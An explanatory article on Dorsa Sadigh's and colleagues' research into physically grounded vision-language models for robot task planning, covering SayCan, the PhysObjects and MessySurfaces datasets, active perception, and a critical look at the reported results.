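# Dorsa Sadigh on physically grounded language models for robotics

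## What does a language model lack when it plans for a robot?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write instructions. Since about 2022, roboticists have used LLMs to turn a plain-language request, such as "tidy the desk", into steps for a robot. Physical grounding means giving the model facts about the actual objects on the desk, from a camera or from the robot's own actions, so that the steps suit those objects.

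Dorsa Sadigh is an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering at Stanford University and heads the ILIAD lab there. According to Stanford HAI's *Dorsa Sadigh*, Sadigh works at the intersection of robot learning and human-robot interaction. Sadigh is the last-named author of two papers on physical grounding, both from ICRA 2024, a large robotics conference. Jensen Gao led the team of eight that wrote *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), which also lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation for Sadigh. Minae Kwon led the team of six that wrote *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

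### How a language model plans

A robot arm can only carry out primitives, which are actions, such as "move this object to the side", that engineers programmed or trained beforehand. A typical planning prompt contains the person's instruction, a list of the objects that a detector found in the camera image, and a list of the primitives. The LLM returns a sequence of primitives, and the robot runs them in order.

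SayCan, a Google system, is the best-known early example. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) ran it on a one-armed, wheeled robot in an office kitchen. They started with the example of a person asking an LLM for help with a spilled drink. The model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot couldn't use it.

Their remedy was to stop the model from writing freely. They gave it a fixed list of skills (their word for primitives), each with a short description, and computed how probable the model made each description as the next step of the plan. They then multiplied that probability by a second one. It came from a value function, a neural network that estimates from the current camera image how likely the robot is to complete the skill if it tries now:

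score of a skill = p(description | instruction and steps so far) × p(success | current state)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, the software adds that skill to the plan, and the process repeats until the option "done" has the highest score. Suppose the LLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no sponge in view, the value function might give picking one up a 0.05 chance of success and finding one a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The real system's plan for a spill was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and stop.

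Human raters accepted 84% of SayCan's plans for 101 instructions, but only 67% when the team removed the value function. The gap was wider on the 11 instructions that tested whether plans fit the current state of the robot and the kitchen, such as "put the coke on the counter" given at different stages of the job. Raters accepted 64% of those plans with the value function and 18% without it.

This is a simple form of grounding. The term goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the problem of mapping symbols or words to something in the physical world that a body can sense or act on, according to *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024). Here it means tying a model's words to facts about the actual scene. SayCan ties them to only one kind of fact, whether an action is likely to work. A value function returns a single number for "pick up the cup", and that number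 may be the same whether the cup is empty or holds cold coffee.

A vision-language model (VLM) can supply more, because it takes an image and a question in words and answers in words. Teams that followed SayCan used VLMs mainly to detect objects and to check whether a step had worked. Gao and colleagues widened the exchange. Their planner, GPT-4, receives the detected objects, the primitives and the instruction, and then generates questions about the objects, with no restriction on their subject. A VLM answers from the image. GPT-4 then either writes a plan or reports that the task is impossible. The text-only planner never sees the picture, so everything it has to go on about this particular scene must pass through the object list and those answers. (Later systems merge the roles: Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, itself a vision-language model, as an aid to robots that "perceive,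 plan [and] think", as Northeastern University (2025) reported.)

### From cups in general to this cup

Gao and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a robot for a cup of water. An LLM is trained on a great deal of text about cups, so it can produce the facts that cups hold drinks, glass breaks more easily than plastic, and a full cup spills when tipped.

The right plan depends on the cup on the counter. If it already holds water, the robot can bring it. If it holds something else, the robot has to empty it or find another cup. A fragile cup also needs more careful handling. The detector outputs the word "cup" in all of these cases, so an LLM that has only that word must guess what the cup holds and how fragile it is.

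The team gave GPT-4 only the object names, the primitives and the instruction, and it produced a correct plan for 33.3% of 51 tasks. They had chosen tasks that depend on physical properties, such as finding a metal container that can hold water, so the figure doesn't measure how often a robot would fail at ordinary household requests. It shows that object names are a poor basis for planning tasks of this kind.

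Another of their tests comes closer to separating general knowledge from knowledge of the particular object. It used PhysObjects, the team's collection of photographs of household objects with human labels. An LLM received the name of each object's category and some labelled examples, but no image. It was right 92.2% of the time about whether a container could be used to carry liquid, but 50.9% of the time about what was in the container. One would expect this gap, because knowing that an object is a mug is nearly enough to tell whether it can carry liquid, but is little help in telling whether there is tea in it.

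A robot's planner can use a vision-language model (VLM) to get information about the objects in front of it, but the VLMs of 2023 did not identify object properties reliably. Gao and colleagues used InstructBLIP, which they describe as the best open model at the time of their experiments. For one property, the contents of containers, it was correct in 35.1% of cases, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 39.5%.

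Kwon and colleagues encountered the same weakness. A VLM might describe a model sports car on a desk without mentioning that somebody built it from Lego, which matters a lot if the instruction is to tidy up. They also raise a problem that better VLMs can't fix. If a bag hides part of the car, the photograph may not show the detail the robot needs. The cup is a clearer example, since an opaque mug photographed from the side looks the same full or empty.

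### Three different gaps

The common claim that language models lack physical understanding can mean at least three things, which require different fixes.

The model may lack general knowledge, such as the fact that glass breaks or that a half-eaten banana belongs in the bin. The LLM would then need more or better training. The system may also misread an image, for example if the photograph shows water in the cup and the VLM answers that the cup is empty. In that case the VLM needs the training. Finally, the observation may be missing, because the camera has not been anywhere that shows the inside of the mug, or because a photograph may not reveal the answer, such as the exact weight of a closed box. Then the robot has to move the camera, or push, lift or open something.

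A fairly simple test can tell these problems apart in a given failure. If the planner is given the true facts about the scene and its plan is still wrong, the trouble lies in the LLM's knowledge or reasoning. If the plan is now right, the next step is to show a person the photograph that the VLM had. If the person can answer the question from it, the VLM misread the photograph. Otherwise, the needed observation was missing.

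Kwon and colleagues mostly assume that LLMs have general knowledge. They cite earlier work saying that LLMs "have enough context for commonsense reasoning", and think the difficulty is connecting that reasoning to what the robot perceives. This seems right for cups and bananas, but it was less true of broader reasoning when SayCan appeared in 2022. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of their system's errors to the LLM, which often ended long tasks too early and had trouble with requests such as a snack "that isn't an apple". The other 35% came from the value functions. Better grounding would not have fixed all of the LLM's mistakes.

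Real cases tend to involve several of these gaps at once. Anirudha Majumdar, a Princeton roboticist and one of Gao's co-authors, gave Communications of the ACM the example of a robot asked for a knife. Whether the robot should hand it over depends on the kind of knife, what the person means to do with it, and whether the person is a child. Any LLM has the general knowledge that children should not get carving knives, but the robot needs the image to tell a carving knife from a butter knife. It may have to turn its camera around to see who is asking. The intended use may not be visible from anywhere, in which case it makes sense for the robot to ask.

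### Sadigh's framing, and an objection to it

Sadigh's own public statements on the subject are mostly questions. In *Foundation Models for Robotics*, slides for a panel at a control-theory conference in December 2023, Sadigh listed several ways to use existing foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One item was how to enable existing VLMs to become "physically and socially grounded". Gao's team worked on physical properties such as material, mass and fragility, while Kwon's worked on the social question of what it is appropriate to do with somebody's belongings. In the lecture slides *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, Sadigh gave a more concrete social example, asking how a robot could know to leave an intricate Lego model alone and put the simpler bricks away. Sadigh does not personally make the step-by-step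 argument about cups in these slides, so it is best read as the position of the research teams.

Sadigh's programme included both using existing models and pretraining large models specifically for robotics. The abstract of a lecture, *Interactive Learning and Control in the Era of Large Models*, describes both approaches. By 2025 the second had become more prominent. In *From Dirt to Data*, a talk at a robotics conference that year, Sadigh spoke about "generalist robot policies", which are single models that control a robot across many tasks.

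In the panel slides, under the heading "One Perspective… maybe a compelling one", Sadigh set out a serious case for ignoring foundation models. On a slide about LLMs as task planners, she asked whether roboticists didn't already know how to do task planning and whether it is "really the bottleneck in robotics". On the next slide, she proposed giving the models a chance anyway.

Many roboticists would put this more strongly. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Jeannette Bohg, a colleague of Sadigh's at Stanford, thinks LLMs have made high-level planning work very well. In Stanford Engineering's summary, robots still lack low-level control, the fine skill needed to turn a doorknob. Stefanie Tellex of Brown University said half-jokingly in Scientific American's *Scientists Are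 Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* that "the language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck".

SayCan's results allow a rough check, because Ahn and colleagues scored plans and executions separately.

| Setting | Correct plan | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, 101 instructions | 81% | 60% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 instructions | 100% | 33% |

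The drawer tasks fully support the objection. Every plan was right, but two thirds of the attempts failed because the robot could not reliably carry out the movements in sequence. The other rows are more mixed. In the real kitchen, bad plans lowered the success rate by about 19 points and bad execution lowered it by a further 21. In the mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, bad plans caused more failures than bad execution. Whether planning or execution is the bottleneck seems to depend on how good the robot's skills already are. As motor control improves, a larger share of the remaining failures should come from choosing the wrong action.

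Roboticists already had a way to plan, but it was laborious and brittle. Ishika Singh, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, told Scientific American that in the classical method, programmers formally define every action, its preconditions and its effects, and the robot fails when it meets something they did not foresee. An LLM removes much of that labour, but the robot still has to find out whether preconditions such as "the cup is empty" hold. Physical facts also matter during execution, since a robot that mistakes glass for plastic may choose the right action and still grip too hard. So some of what a VLM could supply would be useful even if Bohg is right about where the difficulty lies.

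Neither paper can settle the matter, because both teams took execution out of the test. Gao and colleagues made sure the primitives succeeded in their robot trials, so the scores reflect only the quality of the plans. In the robot trials by Kwon and colleagues, experts specified each object's position by hand and defined the grasps for each object. This is a reasonable way to isolate what the planner needs to know, but it makes a high score in either paper evidence about decisions, not execution. A robot that had to find and grasp the objects itself would probably do worse.

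## Can a model learn physical properties from labelled photographs?

People can usually tell from a photograph that a glass cup is more fragile than a plastic bottle. Gao and colleagues tried to give a VLM the same ability by training it on people's judgements of household objects. Earlier teams had trained models on interaction data, the measurements a robot collects by pushing, lifting or otherwise acting on objects. Those data reflect real physical quantities but are hard to collect for more than a small set of objects. Photographs of household objects already existed in large numbers, so Gao's team only had to add labels.

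### The PhysObjects dataset

The photographs come from EgoObjects, a Meta dataset of frames from first-person videos in homes. It covers 4,203 individual objects in 277 categories. The team split the data into training and test sets by object, so a mug in the test set never appears in training, although other mugs do.

The labels cover eight main concepts. Mass, fragility, deformability, material and transparency apply to every object, while contents, "can contain liquid" and "is sealed" apply only to containers. The definitions are practical. For example, one object is more fragile than another if a person would handle it more carefully, and a container can contain liquid if somebody could carry a drink across a room in it without taking particular care. The team collected only test labels for density and liquid capacity, to find out whether training on the main concepts would carry over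 to related ones.

Gao and colleagues left out friction because people find it hard to estimate from an image. The method only works for properties that labellers can judge from a photograph, because the model learns from their labels.

For material and the other categorical concepts, workers chose a label from a list. For mass, fragility and deformability, they compared two objects and said which had more of the property, that the two were equal, or that the answer was unclear. Saying that a sponge is more deformable than a mug is easier than rating its deformability out of ten.

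The team first generated 417,000 annotations automatically from the category names. For example, their rules labelled every wine glass transparent and every television heavier than every pen. Nearly 99% of these annotations compare the mass or deformability of categories that differ obviously. Training without the automatic annotations lowered average accuracy on the harder, human-labelled examples only slightly, from 87.5% to 87.4%.

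The 39,600 crowdsourced annotations were more useful. They came from 573 workers on the Prolific platform, and three workers judged each of the 13,200 examples. One in five of the pairs the team sampled for comparison contained two objects of the same category, such as two bottles, so knowing the objects' names was not enough to answer. A tenth of the questions had known answers, and the team discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of those right. At least two of the three workers agreed on 93.7% of examples, but all three agreed on only 58.1%.

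### How the training works

In InstructBLIP, an image encoder turns the photograph into numbers. A network called the Q-Former condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors for the LLM, which writes the answer (*InstructBLIP*, 2023). Gao and colleagues updated only the Q-Former, so the LLM stayed the same but received different visual information.

Training on categorical labels is straightforward: it raises the probability of the label that people chose. Comparisons need an extra step, because a VLM produces words and a ranking needs numbers. The team asked the VLM about each object separately, for example "Is this object heavy?", and computed a score from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

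s = p(yes) / p(no)

They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, to turn two scores into the probability that a person would call object 1 heavier:

P = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Suppose the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 for a full bottle, so the bottle's score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For a mug, it gives 0.4 to each and the rest to other answers such as "unknown", so the mug's score is 1. The predicted probability that a person would call the bottle heavier is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

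The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the human label:

loss = −[y₁ log P + y₂ log(1 − P)]

Here y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0 if the person chose object 1, and the values are reversed if they chose object 2. Both are 0.5 if the person called the objects equal. If the person chose the bottle, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If they chose the mug, it is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training therefore corrects confident mistakes more strongly. When people call two objects equal, the loss is lowest if the scores match.

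If both scores were ten times larger, 40 and 10, the probability would still be 0.8 and the loss would be the same. The model can learn from comparisons which object is heavier, but not how heavy either one is. This relational grounding is enough for a request such as "bring me the heaviest object", but not for deciding whether something is too heavy for the arm to lift.

### Accuracy on new objects

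The team called the trained model PG-InstructBLIP, with "PG" standing for "physically grounded". The table compares its accuracy on crowdsourced test examples with those of InstructBLIP before this training and an LLM given category names but no image.

| Concept | LLM, names only | InstructBLIP | PG-InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 73.3% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Fragility | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.6% |
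| Deformability | 62.8% | 67.4% | 93.0% |
| Material | 73.9% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Transparency | 82.2% | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| Contents | 50.9% | 35.1% | 83.3% |
| Can contain liquid | 92.2% | 59.4% | 87.5% |
| Is sealed | 80.6% | 74.2% | 87.1% |
| Average | 72.6% | 66.2% | 87.5% |

Training improved accuracy on every concept, and by far the most on contents. The average weights each concept equally, although their sample sizes differ widely. The team had 374 test examples for material but only 31 for "is sealed", so a single container changes the "is sealed" score by about three percentage points.

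Average accuracy on density and liquid capacity, which were not in the training data, rose from 59.8% to 71.7%. Guessing would give about 50%. Some transfer is to be expected, because learning to distinguish metal from plastic helps in judging density. But accuracy fell on two general tests of questions about images, from 71.4% to 67.5% on one and from 52.4% to 48.7% on the other. Gao and colleagues suggest mixing in other image-and-text data during training to prevent this.

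All these figures measure agreement with people's judgments rather than with physical measurements. The correct answer for mass is whatever at least two of three workers said after looking at two photographs. If a closed box looks empty but is full of books, the workers will probably call it light, and the model will be marked correct for agreeing. The test also leaves out examples without a majority and pairs that people judged equal, so it measures how well the model reproduces clear human impressions, which are often but not always physically accurate.

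### Which gap did the training fill?

The LLM scored higher on average without an image than InstructBLIP did with one, but the comparison was uneven, so it isn't good evidence that names are more useful than photographs. The LLM, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, received the true category names and 128 labelled examples per concept, while InstructBLIP received no examples. The names alone don't explain the LLM's lead, because InstructBLIP averaged 65.8% when the team added them to its questions. The examples probably helped a good deal by showing how the workers used terms such as "can contain liquid".

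On that concept, the LLM beat PG-InstructBLIP by three containers out of 64. That difference is too small to show that names work better than photographs, but there is no sign that the photograph helped either. But PG-InstructBLIP led the LLM by about 30 points on fragility, deformability and contents, which can differ a lot between objects with the same name.

Of the three gaps in the previous section, training seems mostly to have fixed the misreading of images. The photographs already held enough information, since people had answered from them, and the LLM inside the VLM learned nothing new because the team had frozen it. They also trained a version with a smaller LLM, which rose from 59.2% to 87.8%, finishing slightly above the larger one. That would be surprising if the LLM's knowledge were the main obstacle, but it isn't conclusive, because a Q-Former can itself learn general associations,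 such as that mugs carry liquid.

"Misreading" may also be too simple a description, because a VLM can fail to detect the tea in a cup, or detect it and still not answer as the workers did. Training on the workers' labels corrects both faults, and accuracy scores don't distinguish them. Training on a tenth of the data significantly improved the model, which suggests that it already had some of the visual information and mainly had to learn how to answer. When the team added the definition of mass to InstructBLIP's question, accuracy on mass rose from 62.2% to 71.1% without any training. But adding definitions lowered accuracy on fragility and transparency, and the overall average fell to 63.0%. So misunderstood terms seem to be part of the problem, but probably not most of it.

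Better LLMs can now infer more from an object's name. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, gave GPT-4.1 only the names of objects and checked its answers against human labels from PhysObjects. It scored 88% on material, 81% on fragility and 79% on deformability. text-davinci-003 had scored 73.9%, 64.9% and 62.8%, but Xu selected objects and scored answers differently, so the gains are approximate. Xu did not test contents, where a name should help least. For properties that mostly follow from the kind of object, the case for training on photographs is weaker than it was in 2023.

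### Plans and robot trials

Gao and colleagues used 51 tasks and photographs of eight real scenes to test whether better answers led to better plans. GPT-4 queried the VLM about the objects, and the VLM returned its three most likely answers for each object with their probabilities. For "bring me the heaviest object", GPT-4 could query whether each object was heavy and compare the probabilities of "yes".

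Relational scores are usable here because GPT-4 adds general knowledge. In the worked example in the team's prompt, a countertop has the highest probability of being heavy, but the planner chooses a lock because a robot can't carry a countertop.

| Type of task | No VLM | InstructBLIP | PG-InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 36.8% | 68.4% | 84.1% |
| Several properties | 27.8% | 27.8% | 94.4% |
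| Common knowledge | 35.7% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| All 51 tasks | 33.3% | 56.9% | 88.2% |

Most of the improvement over InstructBLIP came from tasks that combine properties, such as fetching every metal container that can carry water. One wrong answer can make the plan for such a task fail. If a VLM is right two thirds of the time and a plan depends on two independent answers, both will be right about 44% of the time. On common-knowledge tasks, such as finding the olive oil, the two VLMs differed by one task.

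The 33.3% for planning without a VLM may partly reflect wrong object names, not just how little names reveal about physical properties. The names came from an automatic detector, which made mistakes such as labelling a dumbbell "hair dryer" in a scene where one task was to bring the heaviest object. The comparison between the two VLMs is cleaner because both used the same detections.

The team then ran ten tasks on a Franka robot arm, five in each of two tabletop scenes. Plans made with InstructBLIP succeeded in four tasks, and plans made with PG-InstructBLIP succeeded in nine. To keep execution errors from affecting the score, the researchers recorded each movement by guiding the arm by hand and repeated every plan until the movements worked. The result fits the larger planning test, but ten tasks would be weak evidence by themselves.

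Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ceramic bowl. When the question was "Is this object not plastic?", InstructBLIP gave "yes" a probability of 0.89 and PG-InstructBLIP gave it 0.18. They count InstructBLIP's answer as the mistake, but "yes" is literally correct, because a ceramic bowl is not plastic. The question may be a misprint of "Is this object plastic?". If it isn't, PG-InstructBLIP got a negated question wrong.

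Both models wrongly identified a glass jar as translucent. Asked "Is this object translucent?", InstructBLIP gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 and PG-InstructBLIP 0.91. In PhysObjects, clear glass counts as transparent, and "translucent" means that details are harder to see through the object. The team attributes the error to the unfamiliar question, since the training question was "Is this object transparent, translucent, or opaque?"

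This seems at odds with another of their tests, in which PG-InstructBLIP still averaged 84.1% on reworded questions, but the reworded transparency question still listed the three options. GPT-4 generates its own questions, and the team's prompt encourages yes-or-no questions. A planner's questions about transparency may therefore often take a form that the VLM was never trained on.

### Later uses of the dataset

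Huang, Ponomarenko and colleagues (2024), in *ManipVQA*, combined PhysObjects with datasets about tools and where to grip them. They used only three of the PhysObjects concepts (transparency, liquid storage and sealing), which supplied 7,000 of about 84,000 training samples. Their model, which has a newer LLM and several image encoders, averaged 90.3% on these concepts. They report 84.5% for PG-InstructBLIP and 45.8% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's general VLM at the time.

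The three PG-InstructBLIP scores are identical to those that Gao and colleagues obtained with reworded questions. With the original questions, PG-InstructBLIP averaged 88.2%, which would reduce ManipVQA's lead from about six points to two. GPT-4V's score is also suspiciously low, given that always choosing the most common answer would have averaged 71.5% on Gao and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V had trouble locating the right object in the image and was weak at visual reasoning about physical properties. When they marked the objects for GPT-4V, its average rose only to 47.7%, so locating them was probably not the main problem.

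Another team used the labels without the photographs for *DeliGrasp* (2024), a system that chooses how a robot should grip an object. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 6,000 written descriptions of PhysObjects pairs. Each description included the objects' names and materials and a question, such as which object was more fragile. Such training can improve an LLM's general knowledge of objects, but it can't help a VLM recognize what is in a particular cup.

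There seem to be no published scores for the leading VLMs of 2025 and 2026 on the PhysObjects photographs. *PAC Bench*, which Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake presented at NeurIPS in 2025, is the closest substitute and uses similar labels. It tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions about properties including weight, density, contents and sealing. Average accuracy ranged from 15.4% to 49.4%. Some individual results are hard to believe as measures of visual ability. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% on object colour in one set of photographs and 50.2% in another. Problems with the answer format may explain part of this. The models are also more than a year old, so the test doesn't show whether a current general VLM would match PG-InstructBLIP without special training.

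Xu also examined whether knowledge of physical properties affects a robot's movements, using seven vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. Xu trained simple classifiers to read object properties from the models' internal activations. Using activations from the part that processes the object's name, the classifiers identified material with an accuracy 37 points above chance, but mass and fragility only 19 points above. Xu then made containers heavier in simulation and indicated the change in the instruction or the image. Most of the six models in that trial lifted the full containers no differently from the originals. Two lifted them faster when the contents were visible, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

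## Can a robot find out what one photograph does not show?

PG-InstructBLIP can only answer from the photograph it receives. If a bag covers half of a model car, more training on labels will not reveal the hidden half. Kwon and colleagues therefore had their robot take more photographs. Roboticists call this active perception, which means choosing and making new observations to answer a question.

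The main example is a Lego sports car behind a bag, which the robot should put away only if it turns out to be a simple toy.

### From object list to action

The system starts with a list of the objects on the desk, including "sports car". The LLM, GPT-4, receives the list and the goal of tidying up, but no image. It is prompted to reason about the appropriate way to tidy each object before writing a question. A toy car should be put away, while a model somebody built should stay on display, so GPT-4 asks whether the car is made of Lego. Every question must be answerable with yes or no from a photograph.

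GPT-4 then chooses one of five camera angles: front, back, left, right or top. The prompt contains worked examples, such as viewing cups from above because they might be opaque. The robot takes a close-up from the chosen angle, and InstructBLIP answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". The software adds the answer to GPT-4's notes on the scene, and the next round starts with a new question about each object. At the end, GPT-4 chooses an action from a list, such as leaving the Lego car as it is.

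GPT-4 receives no images of the desk, so it has no information about which side of the car the bag covers. It can only choose an angle that usually suits that kind of question. This works for an opaque mug, which needs a view from above wherever it stands. It is less reliable for the car, because the best angle depends on where the bag is.

The team ran five rounds of questions for every object, regardless of need. For a toy train set, the first question was whether the pieces were connected in a layout, which matters for tidying. By the fourth round, GPT-4 was generating questions about battery-operated components. People rated the later questions less useful and relevant than the early ones.

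### The MessySurfaces dataset

To test the method on more than a few objects, the team asked 51 people to photograph cluttered surfaces. The dataset, MessySurfaces, covers 308 objects on 70 surfaces, 45 of which are office desks. It has one photograph of each whole scene and five close-ups of each object. The team did not use a robot in this test, so "choosing an angle" meant choosing one of five photographs a person had already taken.

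Each object comes with a question that offers five ways to tidy it. An LLM wrote the options by first listing five possible states of the object. For one cup, the options were to leave it if clean and empty, put it on a coaster if full, wash it if it had dried residue, organize the pens if it held any, or throw it away if chipped. Five annotators chose an option after looking at the photographs, and the most popular choice became the correct answer. They agreed 67% of the time on average.

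Kwon and colleagues report that an average of 68% of objects were occluded in the scene photograph. They calculated this from how often annotators said they could not answer a question from that photograph, so the figure probably includes objects that were in plain view but too small to make out.

### Where the improvement came from

The team compared the full method with three reduced versions. One asked no questions, one asked factual questions such as "What color is the cup?", and one asked about tidying but got its answers from the scene photograph alone. They ran each comparison twice, once with InstructBLIP answering the questions and once with people answering them to simulate a nearly perfect VLM. The table shows the full method's lead in percentage points, averaged over both.

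| Full method compared with | MessySurfaces, 308 objects | Robot, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Factual questions | 5 | 13.5 |
| Scene photograph only | 6 | 18 |
| Mean | 12.9 | 15 |

The paper's abstract highlights the two means, a 12.9% improvement on MessySurfaces and a 15% improvement on the robot. The first mean combines one large difference with two small ones, and only the large one is statistically significant. The version that asked no questions had only the objects' names, so it had to guess whether a cup was clean, full or chipped, and any information from a photograph would help with that.

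The scene-only version is the fairest test of active perception, since it asks questions about tidying but takes no close-ups. It scored 6 points below the full method, a difference of about 18 objects. So roughly 22 of the 27.7 points came from asking questions about the original photograph, and only 6 from the close-ups. The 6-point difference may be real, but the test was too small to confirm it, so it is weak support for the paper's statement that active perception is "necessary for grounded commonsense reasoning".

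Active perception had a larger lead in the robot trials, but with 11 objects, a lead of 18 percentage points is only two objects. The team had also arranged the two surfaces, a play area and a collection of rubbish, to make the right action for each object unambiguous.

Tests of the separate steps suggest that the close-ups helped so little because InstructBLIP missed much of the information they added. People could answer 35.5% more questions from the angles GPT-4 chose than from the scene photograph, and 31% more from the front view, so the new photographs did contain information that the first one lacked. But InstructBLIP's accuracy on the questions rose only from 47.98% to 53.21% with one internal LLM, and from 51.95% to 56.30% with another. Guessing among its three possible answers would give about 33%.

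The close-ups showed what the first photograph had missed, but the VLM misinterpreted them. Kwon and colleagues suspect that they were too unlike InstructBLIP's training images. They trained the model further on MessySurfaces but saw no noticeable gain, whereas Gao's team got a large gain from PhysObjects, which has over ten times as many objects.

The results also give little reason to have an LLM choose the angle. With the better of the two VLMs, always using the front view scored 56.74%, slightly higher than using the angles GPT-4 chose.

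People supplied much of what the system needed. The team gave it the correct name of every object in both tests. For the robot, they also specified the object positions, the grasps, and where the camera should go for each of the five views. The grasps depended on the task, because the robot had to grip a can from above to drop it into a recycling bin but from the side to put it on a shelf. The robot could move its camera, but it could not open a box or push the bag aside.

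### Whose idea of tidy?

A robot that sees everything on the desk still needs a standard for what counts as tidy. In MessySurfaces, the standard is the majority view of five English speakers in the United States or Britain. GPT-4's standard comes from its training text, and Kwon and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs' moral and social judgements match those of the people who produced such text. "Commonsense" tidying here therefore means the conventions of a fairly narrow group. An earlier benchmark, *Housekeep* (2022), also relied on human preferences about where objects go in tidy and untidy houses.

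Even people who could use all the photographs often chose an answer that the benchmark counted as wrong. One person left a slightly dusty keyboard alone, while most annotators wanted it cleaned. Another photograph would not help, because the person and the annotators disagreed about how much dust makes a keyboard dirty.

The team ran a small test of whether knowing personal preferences would help. They took nine questions on which the human and the system made the same mistake. A participant judged that a missing preference could explain eight of them and wrote down what each preference might be. The team used one question to adjust GPT-4's prompt and scored the other seven. They report an 86% improvement, which fits six correct answers out of seven.

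The participant wrote these preferences to explain answers already marked as correct, so some of them nearly give the answer away. They also contradict each other. Some dust was acceptable on a game controller, but any sign of dirt was unacceptable on a keyboard or a mouse. The test shows that GPT-4 can follow a stated preference, but not how a robot would learn what a particular person wants. The team accepts that sometimes the robot should ask.

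### Learning where to look

Sadigh was also the last-named author of a follow-up that addressed the fixed number of rounds. Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Explore until Confident*, had a robot drive around a building to answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether the dishwasher is open. At each stop, a VLM estimates how relevant the view is and how probable each answer is. The software combines these estimates into a score for each answer:

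score = relevance × (p(answer) − 1)

The robot rules out an answer when that answer's score falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is −0.7 and the VLM gives "closed" a probability of 0.1. In a view of the dishwasher with relevance 0.9, the score is 0.9 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.81, so the robot rules out "closed". In a view of the hallway with relevance 0.1, the score is −0.09, so the robot keeps "closed" as a possible answer. The robot stops when one answer is left.

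The threshold is set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses about 300 practice cases with known answers. The correct answer is then kept with a chosen probability, such as 90%, provided that new cases resemble the practice ones. This gives the robot a principled reason to stop, but it doesn't make the VLM better at reading images. In simulation, the robot succeeded only about 60% of the time even with the maximum number of steps. Ren and colleagues attribute this largely to wrong answers from the VLM when the relevant object was already in view.

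By 2026, finding the right view had become a serious weakness in itself. *E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) let models steer a camera freely through realistic 3D reconstructions of rooms, with questions that could not be answered from the first view. GPT-5.1, which was also one of the models tested, answered the questions for all the models and graded the answers from 1 to 5. People averaged 3.53, the best model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) 2.79, and random movements 2.28. GPT-5.1 scored 3.60 when given a view that a person had selected, so it could often answer well from the right view, but the models steering the camera often failed to reach one. The grades are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.1 was grading its own answers and the grades correlated only moderately (0.54) with human ratings.

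Training seems to help a lot. In *Toward Ambulatory Vision*, Koo, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small VLM to choose a single movement consisting of a turn, a move forward and another turn. In synthetic rooms, accuracy was 42.38% with no movement, 72.09% when GPT-5 chose the movement and 83.72% when the trained model did. Accuracy with an ideal view was 84.91%. The gain was smaller in scans of real homes, where the score rose from 58.65 to 70.70 out of 100.

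*Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision* (Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues, October 2026) deals more directly with the problem that GPT-4 chooses an angle without knowing what will be visible from it. The method uses questions such as whether a white mug is empty. During training, software renders what the camera would see after each possible movement, and a VLM estimates whether the question could be answered from there. A second model learns to predict those estimates from the current and recent images alone. The robot can then rank its possible movements without trying them.

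This raised the average grade in unfamiliar simulated rooms to 3.05 out of 5, from 2.14 when the same VLM chose movements directly. The trained model also had the best average in 90 trials on a real robot arm, although GPT-5.1 was better at finding a view of the text on a package. The camera sometimes reached a good view but did not stop there. Answering from the most promising view along the way would have raised the grade to 3.16.

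Training data can also come from people at work. In *INSPECT*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used records from a smart-glasses assistant for assembly workers to train a system to choose inspection views. On gearbox images, the share of views that let human raters fully check the assembly rose from 34.8% to 41.7%.

Other teams have built camera movement into the model that controls the arms. *SaPaVe* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must change its view before it can grasp a hidden bowl. *ActiveScale* (2026) describes a single model that moves two arms and a camera together. But *Act, Sense, Act* (2026) argues that most such systems treat looking as an extra head movement rather than a way to resolve uncertainty.

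### Moving the bag

Sometimes no camera angle is enough, because the object is underneath something else. *Zero-shot Interactive Perception* (Sripada, Guerin and Ghalamzan, 2026) uses a VLM, GPT-4o, to choose between moving the camera and pushing, grasping or lifting objects with a real arm. Asked what was under an eraser, the robot pushed the eraser aside and answered correctly in nine of ten trials. It read text on an eraser in eight of ten trials by lifting the eraser to a second camera, and retrieved a pen drive from under clutter in six of ten.

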